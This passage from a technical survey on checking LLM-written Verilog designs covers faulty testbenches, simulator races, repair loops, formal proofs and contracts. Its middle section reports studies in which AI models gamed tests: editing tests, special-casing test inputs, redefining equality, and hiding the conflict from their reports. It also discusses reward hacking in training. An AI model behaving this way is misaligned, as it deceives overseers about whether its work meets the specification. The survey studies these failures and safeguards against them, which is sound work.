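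GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would write better testbenches and better designs. But the rule fails in the same way with any model that misreads a clause consistently. Suppose 18 of the 20 designs lower the divider's `valid` signal after one cycle and two correctly hold it:

| What the testbench expects | Designs that disagree | Verdict on the testbench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `valid` for one cycle (wrong) | 2 of 20 | Correct |
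| `valid` until the receiver is ready (right) | 18 of 20 | Faulty |

The rule accepts the bad testbench and marks the good one for "correction". Claude Haiku read "multiple of 3" the same way all five times, which shows that such agreement does occur. When most designs disagree with a test, a reviewer should reread the clause before changing the test. It also helps to find out whether a generated testbench passed the system's own check, because Qiu and colleagues' system stops after ten restarts and outputs the latest testbench even though it failed.

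### Testing the test setup

The scripts around a testbench can fail too, and their failures look like results. Xiao and colleagues set out to test whether telling a model about security requirements improves the test plans it writes. They prepared 31 designs with four mutants each and scheduled 1,860 model calls. The model provider accepted 1,857 responses as correctly formatted, but only nine passed the validator that checks whether a plan can run.

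The validator enforced a rule about resets that was not in the instructions to the models. A three-call trial beforehand had checked only the format, and the trial's sample response would have broken the same rule. An earlier attempt had ended after eight calls because the provider rejected the response format.

If the researchers had counted each invalid plan as one that caught no faults, they would have blamed the models for their own omission. They did not report any effect of the prompts. They could report only a baseline without AI, a fixed recipe for generating inputs, which caught 36 of the 124 mutants with 32 steps per test, 75 with 64 steps and 78 with 128. Going from 64 to 128 steps raised the count by only three, so the remaining faults needed different tests or different checks.

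*GateTruth* had the opposite problem. When its hidden test files were missing, every mutant failed with the same setup error, and the program counted each one as caught. It reported catching 11 out of 11 mutants without running a test. The repaired version runs the unmodified design first and stops if that fails.

A testbench can also run without checking anything. Kumar (2026), in *Why Your LLM-Generated Testbench Compiles But Doesn't Verify*, describes one that a commercial model wrote for a bridge between two on-chip buses. After an automatic loop had repaired 37 compile errors, its scoreboard made zero comparisons. This is a single case from one engineer, but the problem is easy to detect if the testbench prints how many comparisons it made.

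Before using any score, a reviewer can run a correct design and an obviously broken one through the same scripts. The correct design must pass, and the broken one must fail because of a wrong output, not a missing file.

### Test environments that agents build

Industrial teams usually build testbenches with the Universal Verification Methodology (UVM), a standard framework of reusable parts. *DVBench* asks agents to build complete UVM environments for designs of 142 to 22,722 lines. The agents get the specification and the list of ports, and they can run their testbench on the correct design without seeing its code. The best result came from GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex:

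| Requirement | Environments that met it, out of 95 |
| --- | --- |
| Compiles | 95 |
| Accepts the correct design | 90 |
| Reference model predicts every output | 67 |
| Catches all ten mutants | 53 |
| Reaches 90% on four coverage measures | 35 |
| All of these | 20 |

The agent was better at finding faults than its overall success rate of 21% suggests, since it caught 86% of the mutants on average and often failed only on coverage. But a reviewer who checked only that each environment compiled and accepted a correct design would have approved 90 environments, at least 37 of which missed a fault.

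In 26 of the 90 cases, the agent's reference model was wrong for some legal inputs. The environment still accepted the correct design because the agent's test inputs had the same simplifications as the model, so they never exposed the error. *DVBench* found these errors by replaying input sequences that the agent had not written.

In a breakdown of 50 unsuccessful runs from an earlier round, 35 failed because of insufficient tests, 13 because of faulty reference models and two because simulations ran too long. The missing tests were often similar to ones the agent had written. In one environment, the address and data signals stayed unchanged until the design responded, so a faulty design that read them too late still got the right values. In another, the tests for a network filter didn't include a packet type that differed from the accepted one, hexadecimal 0800, only in its last bit, so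 a filter that ignored that bit passed. In both cases, one carefully chosen change would have helped more than additional random inputs of the same sort.

### Failures that come from the simulator

A correct design can also fail because of the way the simulator orders events. Verilog lets a simulator run events scheduled for the same moment in any order. If a testbench changes an input and checks an output at the same clock edge, the verdict can depend on which happens first. Huang and colleagues found this race in VerilogEval's testbenches, where it made correct designs fail. A delay of one time unit removes it:

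```verilog
// stimulus
@(posedge clk);
#1 in <= $random;       // the #1 is the fix

// checker
always @(posedge clk)
  if (out !== expected) $display("mismatch");
```

The testbench for RTLLM's clock generator samples the clock at the instant the design changes it, and even the reference design gets 20 failures in the open-source simulator Icarus. *GateTruth* left this design out of its scores because another simulator might report no failures.

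Using a second simulator can expose a race, but agreement between simulators doesn't rule one out. *The Simulation Semantics of Synthesisable Verilog* (2025) describes two test programs that give the expected result in all five simulators tried, but only because each simulator happens to run waiting events in the order they arrived.

Explicit delays cause another kind of false fail. The line `assign #10 y = a & b;` updates `y` ten time units after an input changes. If the testbench checks after five units, it reads the old value. A synthesis tool ignores the delay, so the gates would compute the right function. Among 120 pairs of problems and candidate designs, *RTLReviewBench* found three such designs, all with the same logic as the reference.

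It found three more candidates that failed only because of behavior at the start of the simulation. One used an `always @(*)` block, which runs when one of its inputs changes. Icarus produced no input change at time zero, so the output missed its first update. SystemVerilog's `always_comb` avoids this by running once at the start. In the other two cases, the reference design set its output to 0 before the first clock edge, although the specification didn't require it, and the candidate failed only one comparison, out of 100 in one case and 199 in the other.

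One comparison per design can be enough to reverse the result of an experiment. Zhu and Ranawat scored GPT-5.5's 79 pairs of repairs, made with and without the specification, in four ways:

| How they compared outputs | Passes without specification | Passes with specification | Apparent effect of the specification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the first cycle | 60 | 51 | −11.4 points |
| From the second cycle | 72 | 78 | +7.6 points |
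| After a proper reset | 71 | 78 | +8.9 points |
| Formal equivalence check | 71 | 78 | +8.9 points |

When the testbench included the first cycle, giving the model the specification seemed to make it worse at repairing code. When the testbench left that cycle out, the specification seemed to help, but one repair that the formal check rejected still passed. Zhu and Ranawat recommend that anyone publishing such scores state the initial values, the reset sequence, the first cycle compared and how unknown values were treated.

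When a single design fails, the time of the first mismatch is a good clue. If every mismatch comes before the first reset, the reviewer should check whether any clause defines the outputs that early. If one does, changing the testbench to skip those cycles would remove the only test of that clause. If the mismatches vanish when the testbench samples a moment later, the likely cause is a race or an explicit delay, though a design that responds late can look the same. The reviewer should change the testbench only if a clause justifies it, and should rerun the mutants afterwards.

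## When the model writing the design can see the tests

Even a carefully checked testbench can mislead a reviewer if the model used it to write the design. Many systems run the golden testbench on each draft, send the failures back to the model and stop when none remain. Developers also train models on testbench results. Both processes select for designs that pass the testbench, whether or not they meet the specification.

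### What a repair loop selects for

Retrying until a design passes is enough to produce false passes. Suppose a model always writes a compliant design for 80 of 100 problems and never does for the other 20, but each attempt at those 20 has a 5% chance of passing anyway. With one attempt per problem, about 81 designs pass and one of them is wrong. If the system instead generates up to 20 designs per problem, stopping when one passes, about 13 of the 20 hard problems also yield a passing design, because 1 − 0.95²⁰ is 64%. The pass rate rises from 81% to 93%, though the model meets no more specifications, and 14% of the passes are now false.

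Real loops also tell the model what to change. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAGE*, describe a system in which separate agents write the testbench, write the RTL, judge it and debug it. MAGE scores each candidate design *r* by

$$s(r) = 1 - \frac{m(r)}{tc(r)}$$

where *m* is the number of mismatches and *tc* the number of comparisons. The debugging agent proposes a repair for each of the best candidates, and the system keeps the repair or the original, whichever scores higher. It repeats this until a candidate scores 1 or the attempts run out. The agent sees the inputs, the actual outputs and the expected outputs for the cycles leading up to the first mismatch. If a golden testbench exists, MAGE builds its own testbench from that and the specification together.

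*ACE-RTL* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model trained on RTL to write the code, then runs that code against the benchmark's tests. When a test fails, Claude Sonnet 4 compares the expected signals with the actual ones and writes advice for the next attempt. The system can run several attempts in parallel, and it stops them all as soon as one passes. Deng and colleagues compare the accumulated advice to "an augmented specification", which is accurate because every failure adds one of the testbench's expected values to the requirements the model works from.

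If the expected values are right, changing the design to match them moves it towards compliance, at least on the inputs tested. If a value is wrong, the change moves the design away from compliance. The divider's specification, for example, requires quotient 0 for a zero divisor. If the testbench's expected value is 65,535, a compliant design fails and the log shows both numbers. The model then changes the design to output 65,535, which violates the specification. Unless the loop lets the model dispute a test, the only other possible outcome is that it runs out of attempts.

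### An audit of three benchmarks

Li and colleagues looked for such cases in VerilogEval, RTLLM and the standalone part of ChipBench. Of the 236 problems, 26 had a defect that could change the verdict:

| Class | Defect | Problems | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contradictory (9) | The prompt specifies one behaviour and the testbench expects another | VerilogEval 62, 93, 149; ChipBench 4–7, 15, 33 | VerilogEval 149, which one system failed in nearly the same way on every attempt |
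| Unreliable (9) | The testbench is faulty | ChipBench 8, 9, 10 and 13; RTLLM `radix2_div`, `freq_divbyeven`, `clkgenerator` and the fixed-point adder and subtractor | `clkgenerator`, where even the reference design fails |
| Ambiguous (8) | The prompt is open or inconsistent, and the testbench accepts one reading | VerilogEval 153; RTLLM `pulse_detect`, `ring_counter`, `serial2parallel`; ChipBench 2, 17, 27, 34 | `pulse_detect`, where models and testbench differ over the cycle in which the output rises |

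The defects affect 3% of the problems in VerilogEval, 16% in RTLLM and 47% in ChipBench. These counts depend on judgement, and *RTL-BenchMT* found twice as many flawed problems in VerilogEval v2.

Any pass on a contradictory problem is a violation. Li and colleagues ran several systems on all 236 problems, with and without access to the golden testbench. In each cell, the number for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes before the one for Gemini 4 Argon:

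| Golden testbench | System | Sound (210) | Contradictory (9) | Unreliable (9) | Ambiguous (8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden | One call | 198 / 200 | 0 / 1 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 5 |
| Hidden | MAGE | 203 / 202 | 0 / 1 | 6 / 5 | 1 / 5 |
| Hidden | Li and colleagues' method | 202 / 201 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 3 | 1 / 4 |
| Visible | MAGE | 209 / 210 | 6 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 6 / 7 |
| Visible | ACE-RTL | 209 / 210 | 4 / 8 | 5 / 6 | 6 / 7 |
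| Written into the prompt | Li and colleagues' method | 205 / 204 | 6 / 6 | 3 / 5 | 7 / 7 |

The two MAGE rows give the cleanest comparison, because the same system ran with and without the tests. Seeing the tests let MAGE pass 18 more problems with Flash and 20 more with Argon. In both cases, 12 of the extra passes came from the 26 defective problems, and six or seven of those 12 designs definitely violated the specification. So most of the apparent improvement came from problems where passing is poor evidence that a design meets its specification.

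With Argon, MAGE and ACE-RTL each passed eight of the nine contradictory problems. With Flash, MAGE passed six and ACE-RTL passed four. Nine problems are too few to establish a trend, but a stronger model may well be better at working out what a faulty test requires. Argon also passed one contradictory problem without seeing the testbench. It may have remembered the published reference design or guessed what the problem's author meant.

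Li's team developed a method that proves each design against a formal contract. With the original prompts, it passed none of the nine. The team then added the testbench's behaviour to every prompt and let it override the original text wherever the two conflicted. With this change, the method passed six of the nine with either model. The proofs still held, but the contract now included the testbench's errors.

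Systems that repair designs against the golden tests now reach perfect scores. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes HORIZON, an agent that edits a design, runs the benchmark's tests and saves only versions that pass. With GPT-5.3, it passed the tests for every problem in VerilogEval, RTLLM, ChipBench and nine categories of CVDP, except one ChipBench problem whose specification and tests conflict. On CVDP's code-completion problems, its pass rate rose from 3.2% after one iteration to 100% after 82.

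If the audit is right, a model that followed every VerilogEval prompt could solve at most 153 of the 156 problems. If HORIZON used the same prompts, its perfect score therefore includes at least three designs that violate their specifications. The HORIZON paper itself warns of "over-solving", in which an agent fits its RTL to the observed failures or to quirks of the test program, and notes that existing RTL benchmarks generally have no way to detect it.

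### Following the test or gaming it

These results show that the tests and the prompts conflict, but not why the models followed the tests. A model in a repair loop has good reason to treat a failed test as a correction from someone who knows the requirements better. Engineers do this too, and the test is sometimes right; *RTL-BenchMT* resolves such conflicts by rewriting the description.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) examined this choice more directly, in software. It used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests of existing programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written description. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different results for the same input, so no consistent program can pass. The tasks were 103 short problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real projects from SWE-bench.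 For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that the original correct repair still passed.

The instructions told models to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, and not to tailor the code to it. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, though only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the exact test input, redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded, or counted calls and changed the answer on the second one. These are hard to call a reasonable reading of the task. A Verilog design could similarly use a cycle counter to change its output at a particular cycle, since a testbench with a fixed seed applies the same inputs at the same cycles on every run.

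Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran a similar experiment on newer models. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four sound tests and one that contradicted the specification. The instructions told the agent to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts:

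| Model | Edited the tests or fitted the code to the bad one | Clearly explained the conflict when it did so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 of 120 |

In one task, the specification required the standard Celsius-to-Fahrenheit conversion, but a test expected 210 instead of 212 for the boiling point of water. GPT-5.6 added a special case and reported that its code preserved the tests' "explicit 100°C calibration expectation".

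Ozer and Nti then added a sentence to the instructions that gave the specification priority over the tests and asked the agent to report conflicts between them. In 280 further attempts, none of the seven models fitted its code to the bad test, and the agent reported the conflict in 279. So the models could follow the specification, and most of the earlier behaviour came from instructions that didn't give either the specification or the tests priority.

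The agents usually seem to have followed the bad test knowingly. Two models, xAI's Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol (which also judged its own attempts), read the reasoning, code and reports from the 467 attempts that followed it. They agreed that in 97% of them the agent's reasoning showed that it had recognised the conflict, and that in 34% the agent called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. Following the test may be defensible when nobody has said whether it or the specification comes first, but leaving the conflict out of the report is much harder to defend. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers mathematics and office work as well as coding, also found that frontier models are still highly prone to cheating.

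MAGE and ACE-RTL may involve less of this than the Python experiments, because their loops present each failure to the model as a design error.

### Training on testbench results

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many designs, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring designs more likely. A weak testbench can therefore affect every design the model writes afterwards, including designs for problems that have no testbench.

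*QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with a reward of 1 if its answer has the right format and its design's outputs match those of a reference design in simulation, and 0 otherwise. For circuits without registers, the simulation applies 100 sequences of 1,000 random inputs. Circuits with registers get two sets of sequences, one with an orderly reset and one with resets at random times. On RTLLM v1.1, this training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 57.4% to 72.9%.

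To test the reward, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 insert subtle errors into circuits with registers. Their testbench caught 65% of the errors and wrongly rejected 0.3% of correct designs, while a testbench that DeepSeek-V3 wrote caught 40% and wrongly rejected 7.6%. Some of the inserted errors may not have changed the circuit's behaviour, so the true detection rate could be higher. Still, up to 35% of designs with such errors would earn the full reward.

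Random inputs also tend to miss the same rare cases in every task. A random 32-bit divisor would be zero in about one in 43,000 of these 100,000-input runs, so a model that never handled division by zero would almost never lose reward for it.

*VeriReason* (2025) scores designs on at least 100 test inputs per specification and checks each testbench on designs known to be good or bad. *QiMeng-SALV* (2025) compares individual output signals with a reference, so training can use the correct parts of a faulty design. In *ChipSeek* (2025), the model that writes the testbench is given the code as well as the description, so the testbench's expected values may repeat the code's mistakes.

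*Insights from Verification* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriPrefer, a training method with that problem built in. GPT-4o writes a testbench from the specification, then revises the expected values until the original code passes. If that code violates the specification, the training then rewards designs that violate it in the same way.

Wang and colleagues also report what they think is a case of a model gaming its reward. They trained a fine-tuned Qwen model in two main ways. One method showed it pairs of designs and favoured the design that passed more tests. The other paid a numerical reward equal to the share of tests passed. For comparison, they also tried a numerical reward for textual similarity to the original code:

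| Further training | RTLLM v2, pass@1 | VerilogEval v2, pass@1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Pairs, ranked by tests passed | 52.4% | 49.3% |
| Numerical reward for tests passed | 49.3% | 45.4% |
| Numerical reward for textual similarity | 48.0% | 46.2% |

They attribute the lower scores in the third row to reward hacking, meaning that the model learned to pass the training tests without writing better designs. The evidence for this is weak because the similarity reward, which uses no tests, also lowered the scores. The training algorithm or its settings may be the cause. To show reward hacking, they would need a model whose training reward rose while an independent check found more violations.

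Researchers still dispute whether training amplifies false passes. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) summarises earlier work in which incorrect rewards at rates of up to 20% lowered performance by less than one point, and in which the trained model's wrong programs were ones the untrained model already wrote. In its own experiments, training spread a shortcut more when it worked on many prompts, though the direction of the change depended on the size of the training steps. If this carries over to RTL, a gap that every testbench shares, such as a receiver that is always ready, is more dangerous than unrelated mistakes in individual testbenches. *VERIRL* (2025) tries to reduce noise in the rewards by rescoring designs, but rescoring can't reveal a fault that none of the tests exposes.

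### Safeguards and their costs

**Hidden tests.** A model can't fit its code to tests it never sees. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, passes on the impossible tasks fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored the ordinary scores, though models could still write special cases for the tests. With the golden testbench hidden, MAGE passed six fewer of the 210 sound problems with Flash and eight fewer with Argon. The real loss may be smaller, because some of the extra passes MAGE got with access to the testbench could be false.

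Tests stay hidden from the model only if their results are hidden too. CVDP hides its test program from the model, but HORIZON's agent received the simulator messages and failure traces, which often contain the expected values. Yu and colleagues recommend giving agents detailed feedback during repair and keeping separate checks for the final score, such as randomised tests, an independent reference model or a formal proof. If the model sees why a design failed the final check, the next version needs a new check.

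If a test contradicts the specification, a design that meets the specification will fail the test even when it is hidden from the model. Somebody therefore has to compare each failure with the specification before rejecting the design.

Every design that survives a repair loop passes the test suite used in the loop, so passing is weak evidence that a design complies with the specification. A second suite by another author can expose designs that fit the first suite's errors or gaps. This takes roughly as much work as writing another testbench, plus the time to settle disagreements between the two. The second author should work only from the specification. MAGE has agents with separate conversations write the testbench and the RTL, partly because code tends to bias tests written alongside it. Both agents can still misread the same clause, so a person or a different model is a better second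 author.

**An instruction to report conflicts** is the easiest safeguard to add. On LiveCodeBench tasks whose tests conflict with the specification, replacing "pass all tests" in the prompt with an instruction to stop and explain when a test is faulty cut GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1%. The rate for OpenAI's older o3 fell from over 85% to 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks, a similar change lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting GPT-5 end a task by flagging it for a person brought that down to 9%, with a fairly small loss of performance on ordinary tasks, but this option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

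The instruction works only if the model detects the conflict. One wrong value is easy to spot among five short Python tests, but a wrong cycle in a long simulation log may look like an ordinary bug. The loop must also be able to act on the model's report. ACE-RTL ends in success only when every test passes, so it would keep trying to repair a design that fails a test because the test is wrong. An engineer would have to add a third outcome, in which the design fails a named test, the model cites the clause of the specification that the test contradicts, and a person decides which is right.

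## Using formal proof, and what the proof is about

A formal proof covers every input sequence that its assumptions allow, whereas a second test suite only samples a design's behaviour. But a proof needs something formal to compare the design with, such as a reference design, a software model, a set of assertions, a contract or an older version of the same code, because no tool can prove a design correct against English prose. The proof is only useful to a reviewer if what the design is compared with matches the specification.

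### Proving a design equal to a reference

To compare two circuits without registers, an equivalence checker feeds both the same inputs *x* and combines their outputs into one error signal:

$$e(x) = \bigvee_i \big(y_i(x) \neq y'_i(x)\big)$$

The signal is 1 if any pair of outputs differs. A solver either finds an input that makes the signal 1, which is a counterexample, or proves that no such input exists.

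Registers complicate this because the outputs also depend on earlier inputs. The incrementer from the background section stores `d` in `r` and outputs `r + 1`. Another version stores `d + 1` in a register `s`, resets `s` to 1 and outputs it directly. If the tool starts from arbitrary register values, such as `r` = 5 and `s` = 9, the outputs are 6 and 9, but the two circuits can never hold those values at the same time. The proof needs an invariant, a relation that holds in every reachable state, in this case `s` = `r` + 1. It holds after reset, when `r` is 0 and `s` is 1, and after every later clock edge, which stores `d` in `r` and `d + 1` in `s`. The outputs therefore match in every cycle after the reset. Tools find many invariants by themselves, but when they miss one, the check may be inconclusive.

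Trusted RTL rarely exists for a new design, but companies often have a software model, because architects write one in C or C++ to settle the behaviour before anyone writes RTL. *FormalRTL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used such models to guide generation as well as to check the result. A compiler splits the C code into functions and works out which depend on which. A language model then writes an RTL module for each function, starting with those that depend on no others, and an equivalence checker compares each module with its C function. If they differ, the language model gets the counterexample and tries to repair the code, up to 20 times.

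They ran each module 20 times with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. These are some of the harder modules, taken from 16-bit floating-point arithmetic and from HiFloat8, an 8-bit format used in Huawei's AI chips:

| Module | Equivalent at the first attempt | Equivalent after repairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit, adds magnitudes | 35% | 85% |
| 16-bit, subtracts magnitudes | 5% | 95% |
| 16-bit multiplier | 15% | 95% |
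| HiFloat8 adder, no registers | 70% | 100% |
| HiFloat8 adder, with registers | 20% | 70% |

The complete 16-bit adder averaged 1,130 lines. It needs both of the first two modules, so if their failures are independent, at most about 81% of full runs would succeed. When the researchers instead gave the model the C code as plain text and had it debug the whole adder at once, the model never succeeded. On one HiFloat8 module, repair succeeded in 95% of runs with counterexamples and 55% without them.

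All of these designs do arithmetic, which a C function describes well. The researchers left complex control logic for later work. Equivalence with a C function also doesn't guarantee that a circuit is fast. The slowest path through the generated 16-bit multiplier took 3.54 nanoseconds, compared with 2.50 for an engineer's version.

The comparison also depends on a harness, a short program that gives both models the same inputs. It defines which inputs are legal, how many clock cycles the RTL gets and which outputs must match. For the faulty divider `div16`, the C model might be two lines:

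```c
q = a / b;
r = a % b;
```

C doesn't define division by zero, so whoever writes the harness will probably have the tool assume that `b` isn't zero. A simple harness would also reset the circuit once, keep `ready` at 1 and compare the results after 17 cycles. `div16` always computes the correct quotient under these conditions, so the tool would prove it equivalent to the C model. The proof would not detect the missing error flag, the lost result or the asynchronous reset, which the testbench also failed to detect.

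FormalRTL has GPT-5 write the harness from a few examples, so a language model partly decides what the proof covers. *Spec-Driven Hardware Evolution via Executable Contract Refinement and Proof-Guided RTL Update* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead requires an engineer to approve the C model and harness, together called an "executable contract", before a language model changes any RTL. Before that review, the system tests the contract on old and new behaviour. It also checks that the assumptions allow all legal inputs and no illegal ones, that the timing lines up, and that the harness compares every output it should.

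A reviewer who gets a proof of equivalence should ask for the harness as well as the C model. If the check fails, the counterexample is a reason to reread the specification, since the mismatch may come from an arbitrary choice in the reference.

### Proving assertions

Property checking doesn't need a second design. The divider's clause C3 requires the circuit to hold its result until the receiver accepts it, and an engineer can write that as one assertion:

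```verilog
assert property (@(posedge clk)
  !rst && valid && !ready |=> valid && $stable({q, r, error}));
```

If the result is valid, the receiver isn't ready and there is no reset at one clock edge, then `valid` must still be 1 at the next edge and the three outputs must not have changed. On `div16`, a formal tool would return a counterexample in which a division finishes while `ready` is 0 and `valid` falls one cycle later.

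A compliant divider could fail this assertion too if the tool started a new division while the old result was waiting. The specification forbids that, so the engineer adds it as an assumption about the surroundings:

```verilog
assume property (@(posedge clk) valid && !ready |-> !start);
```

Small choices in an assertion can change how much it covers. Many engineers would leave out `!rst` and write `disable iff (rst)`, which cancels the check as soon as `rst` rises. If somebody fixes the handshake in `div16` but not the reset, an asynchronous reset can still clear a waiting result between two clock edges. The assertion above detects this, but the version with `disable iff` doesn't.

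**Vacuous proofs.** Suppose the engineer copies the testbench's receiver into the formal setup and assumes that `ready` is always 1. The condition `valid && !ready` then never occurs, so the assertion holds for `div16` and for any other circuit. Engineers call such a proof vacuous. Contradictory assumptions have the same effect on every assertion at once, because no input sequence satisfies them all. A cover statement exposes the problem:

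```verilog
cover property (@(posedge clk) !rst && valid && !ready);
```

The tool now searches for a sequence in which the condition occurs. If it proves that no such sequence exists, either an assumption is too strong or the design never produces a result. Every assertion with a triggering condition needs a check like this before anyone relies on its proof.

A missing assumption can also make a correct assertion fail. In *Will AI mess my RTL?*, Homs, Palomar and colleagues (2026) found that a correct assertion about a processor's scoreboard (the block that tracks unfinished instructions) failed until they assumed that the `flush` input stayed at 0. They left adding assumptions to an engineer rather than automating it, because a premature assumption can make a faulty design pass.

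**Inconclusive proofs.** A tool may run out of time or memory before it finds a proof or a counterexample. It can then often report that no violation occurs within a certain number of cycles of reset. For `div16`, the shortest sequence that breaks C3 takes about 20 clock edges, so a bounded check of 15 edges would find no violation. A bounded result is still useful if the reviewer compares the bound with the number of cycles the circuit's longest operation takes.

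Invariants can help finish such a proof. In their survey, Zheng and colleagues describe systems in which a language model proposes invariants and a formal tool checks each one. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false proof, because the tool uses only invariants it has proved. Splitting a large design into modules, each with its own properties, also helps.

A divider that returns 0 for every division satisfies the assertion about C3, which checks that the result is held but not that it is correct. A divider that never raises `valid` also satisfies it. The other clauses need their own assertions, including one that requires a result within 18 cycles. A reviewer can use mutants to check whether the set is complete enough. If the reviewer removes the zero-divisor case from a compliant divider and every assertion still holds, no assertion in the set covers C2.

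### How accurately models write assertions

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated SVA Generation with LLMs*, measured how well models translate a precise English description of one property into a SystemVerilog assertion. They took about 80,000 assertions from an industrial collection, had GPT-5.2 describe each in English, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. A formal tool then checked whether the model's assertion and the original implied each other. They compared general-purpose models with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they had fine-tuned on the rest of the collection:

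| Nesting depth | Gemini 3 Flash, equivalent | Fine-tuned model, equivalent | Fine-tuned model, compiles and equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | – | 96.9% | 96.5% |
| 2 | 64.7% | 89.2% | 87.9% |
| 3 | 53.1% | 79.1% | 66.3% |
| 4 | 44.6% | 62.1% | 46.1% |

The two middle columns count only assertions that compiled. Depth 2 includes simple fixed delays, and depth 4 means timing rules nested several levels deep. Gemini 3 Flash was the best of the general models, but even at depth 2 about a third of its compiled assertions had the wrong meaning.

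A wrong assertion can accept faulty designs or reject correct ones, depending on the error. If the model leaves `$stable` out of the handshake assertion, the assertion is weaker than the clause and will pass a design that changes the quotient while the receiver waits. If it leaves out `!ready`, the assertion is too strong and rejects designs that correctly lower `valid` after a transfer. Some wrong assertions are neither weaker nor stronger than the original, so they can cause both kinds of error. At depth 4, these made up 29–32% of the general models' valid assertions and about 20% of the fine-tuned model's.

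Newer models such as Gemini 4 and GPT-6 probably do better than this. The comparison also favours the fine-tuned model, which was trained on the same collection. An unclear description by GPT-5.2 would also count as an error by the translator. But the task was easier than a reviewer's, because each description already isolated one property, whereas a reviewer starts from a whole specification and has to decide which properties to write.

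Whether the model is given the RTL also affects the assertions it writes. Zheng and colleagues separate methods that write assertions from the specification alone from those that also use the code. Access to the code helps the model find the right signal names and delays, but it may then write assertions that repeat the code's mistakes. A reviewer can give the model the port list and any internal names it needs, and take the required behaviour only from the specification's clauses. Such assertions will sometimes fail on accepted designs, as many did on the OpenTitan blocks because the RTL departed from its documentation. Automatically rewriting the failing assertions until they passed would have hidden those discrepancies.

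### Deriving a design from a contract

Instead of checking a finished design, a tool can prove each step of its construction. This is how the contract-based method works that Li and colleagues compared with MAGE and ACE-RTL. A language model first translates the specification into a contract in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The contract has the form

$$w : [\text{pre}, \text{dur}, \text{post}] \mid \text{env}$$

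where *w* lists the variables the circuit may change. The condition "pre" holds at the start, "dur" must hold throughout, and "post" must hold at the end. The design may rely on "env", which describes its surroundings.

Their example is a circuit that computes the greatest common divisor (gcd) of two positive numbers held in 8-bit registers `a` and `b`. The gcd of the registers must always equal the gcd of their initial values, and when the registers become equal, their common value is the answer. The contract's main part is therefore one condition that must hold throughout:

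$$\gcd(a,b) = \gcd(a_0,b_0)$$

Here $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the initial values. The condition "post" is false because the circuit never stops running, and "env" is true because the circuit relies on nothing outside it. The contract does not specify an algorithm.

The model then makes design decisions, and Dafny checks each one before the system applies it. The model first chooses an invariant, which here combines the starting condition with the gcd condition. Dafny checks that the invariant holds at reset and implies the gcd condition. After that, the system only has to ensure that if the invariant holds before a single clock cycle, it also holds afterwards.

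Next the model splits that cycle into three cases, `a > b`, `a < b` and `a = b`, and Dafny checks that they cover every possibility. For the first case, the model proposes `a - b` as the new value of `a`. This preserves the gcd, because any number that divides both `a` and `b` also divides their difference, and any number that divides `b` and the difference also divides `a`. The second case is the mirror image, and in the third the registers already hold the answer. In Verilog, the result would look like this:

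```verilog
always @(posedge clk)
  if (a > b)      a <= a - b;
  else if (a < b) b <= b - a;
```

Starting from 30 and 18, it runs as follows:

| Clock edges | `a` | `b` | gcd | `a + b` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30 | 18 | 6 | 48 |
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 6 | 30 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The last column guarantees that the circuit reaches an answer. The sum is a positive whole number that falls at every edge while the registers differ. It can't fall forever, so the registers eventually become equal. In one scenario the paper describes, the model first requires the sum to fall in every cycle. Dafny returns a counterexample with `a = b`, where no smaller pair has the same gcd. The system then goes back, splits the cycle into cases and requires the sum to fall only while the registers differ.

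To keep the example short, Li and colleagues left progress out of the contract and proved it separately with this sum. Without that proof, a circuit that never changed either register would satisfy the contract, because the gcd would stay the same. The prose requires a circuit that computes something, so a reviewer who read only that a design was "proved against its contract" could approve a useless one.

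Their system checks a contract in several ways before starting on the design. Static checks look for syntax errors and constructs that hardware can't implement. Dafny then tests whether the clauses are consistent, whether they constrain every output and register, and whether they agree with any tables and diagrams it can check formally. The gcd condition involves both registers, so the contract without progress would probably pass these tests. Finally, the system translates the contract back into English, and a language model compares that text with the original specification. If a check fails, the model revises the contract. Each clause is labelled with the requirement it came from, and an engineer can also amend the contract before the design work begins.

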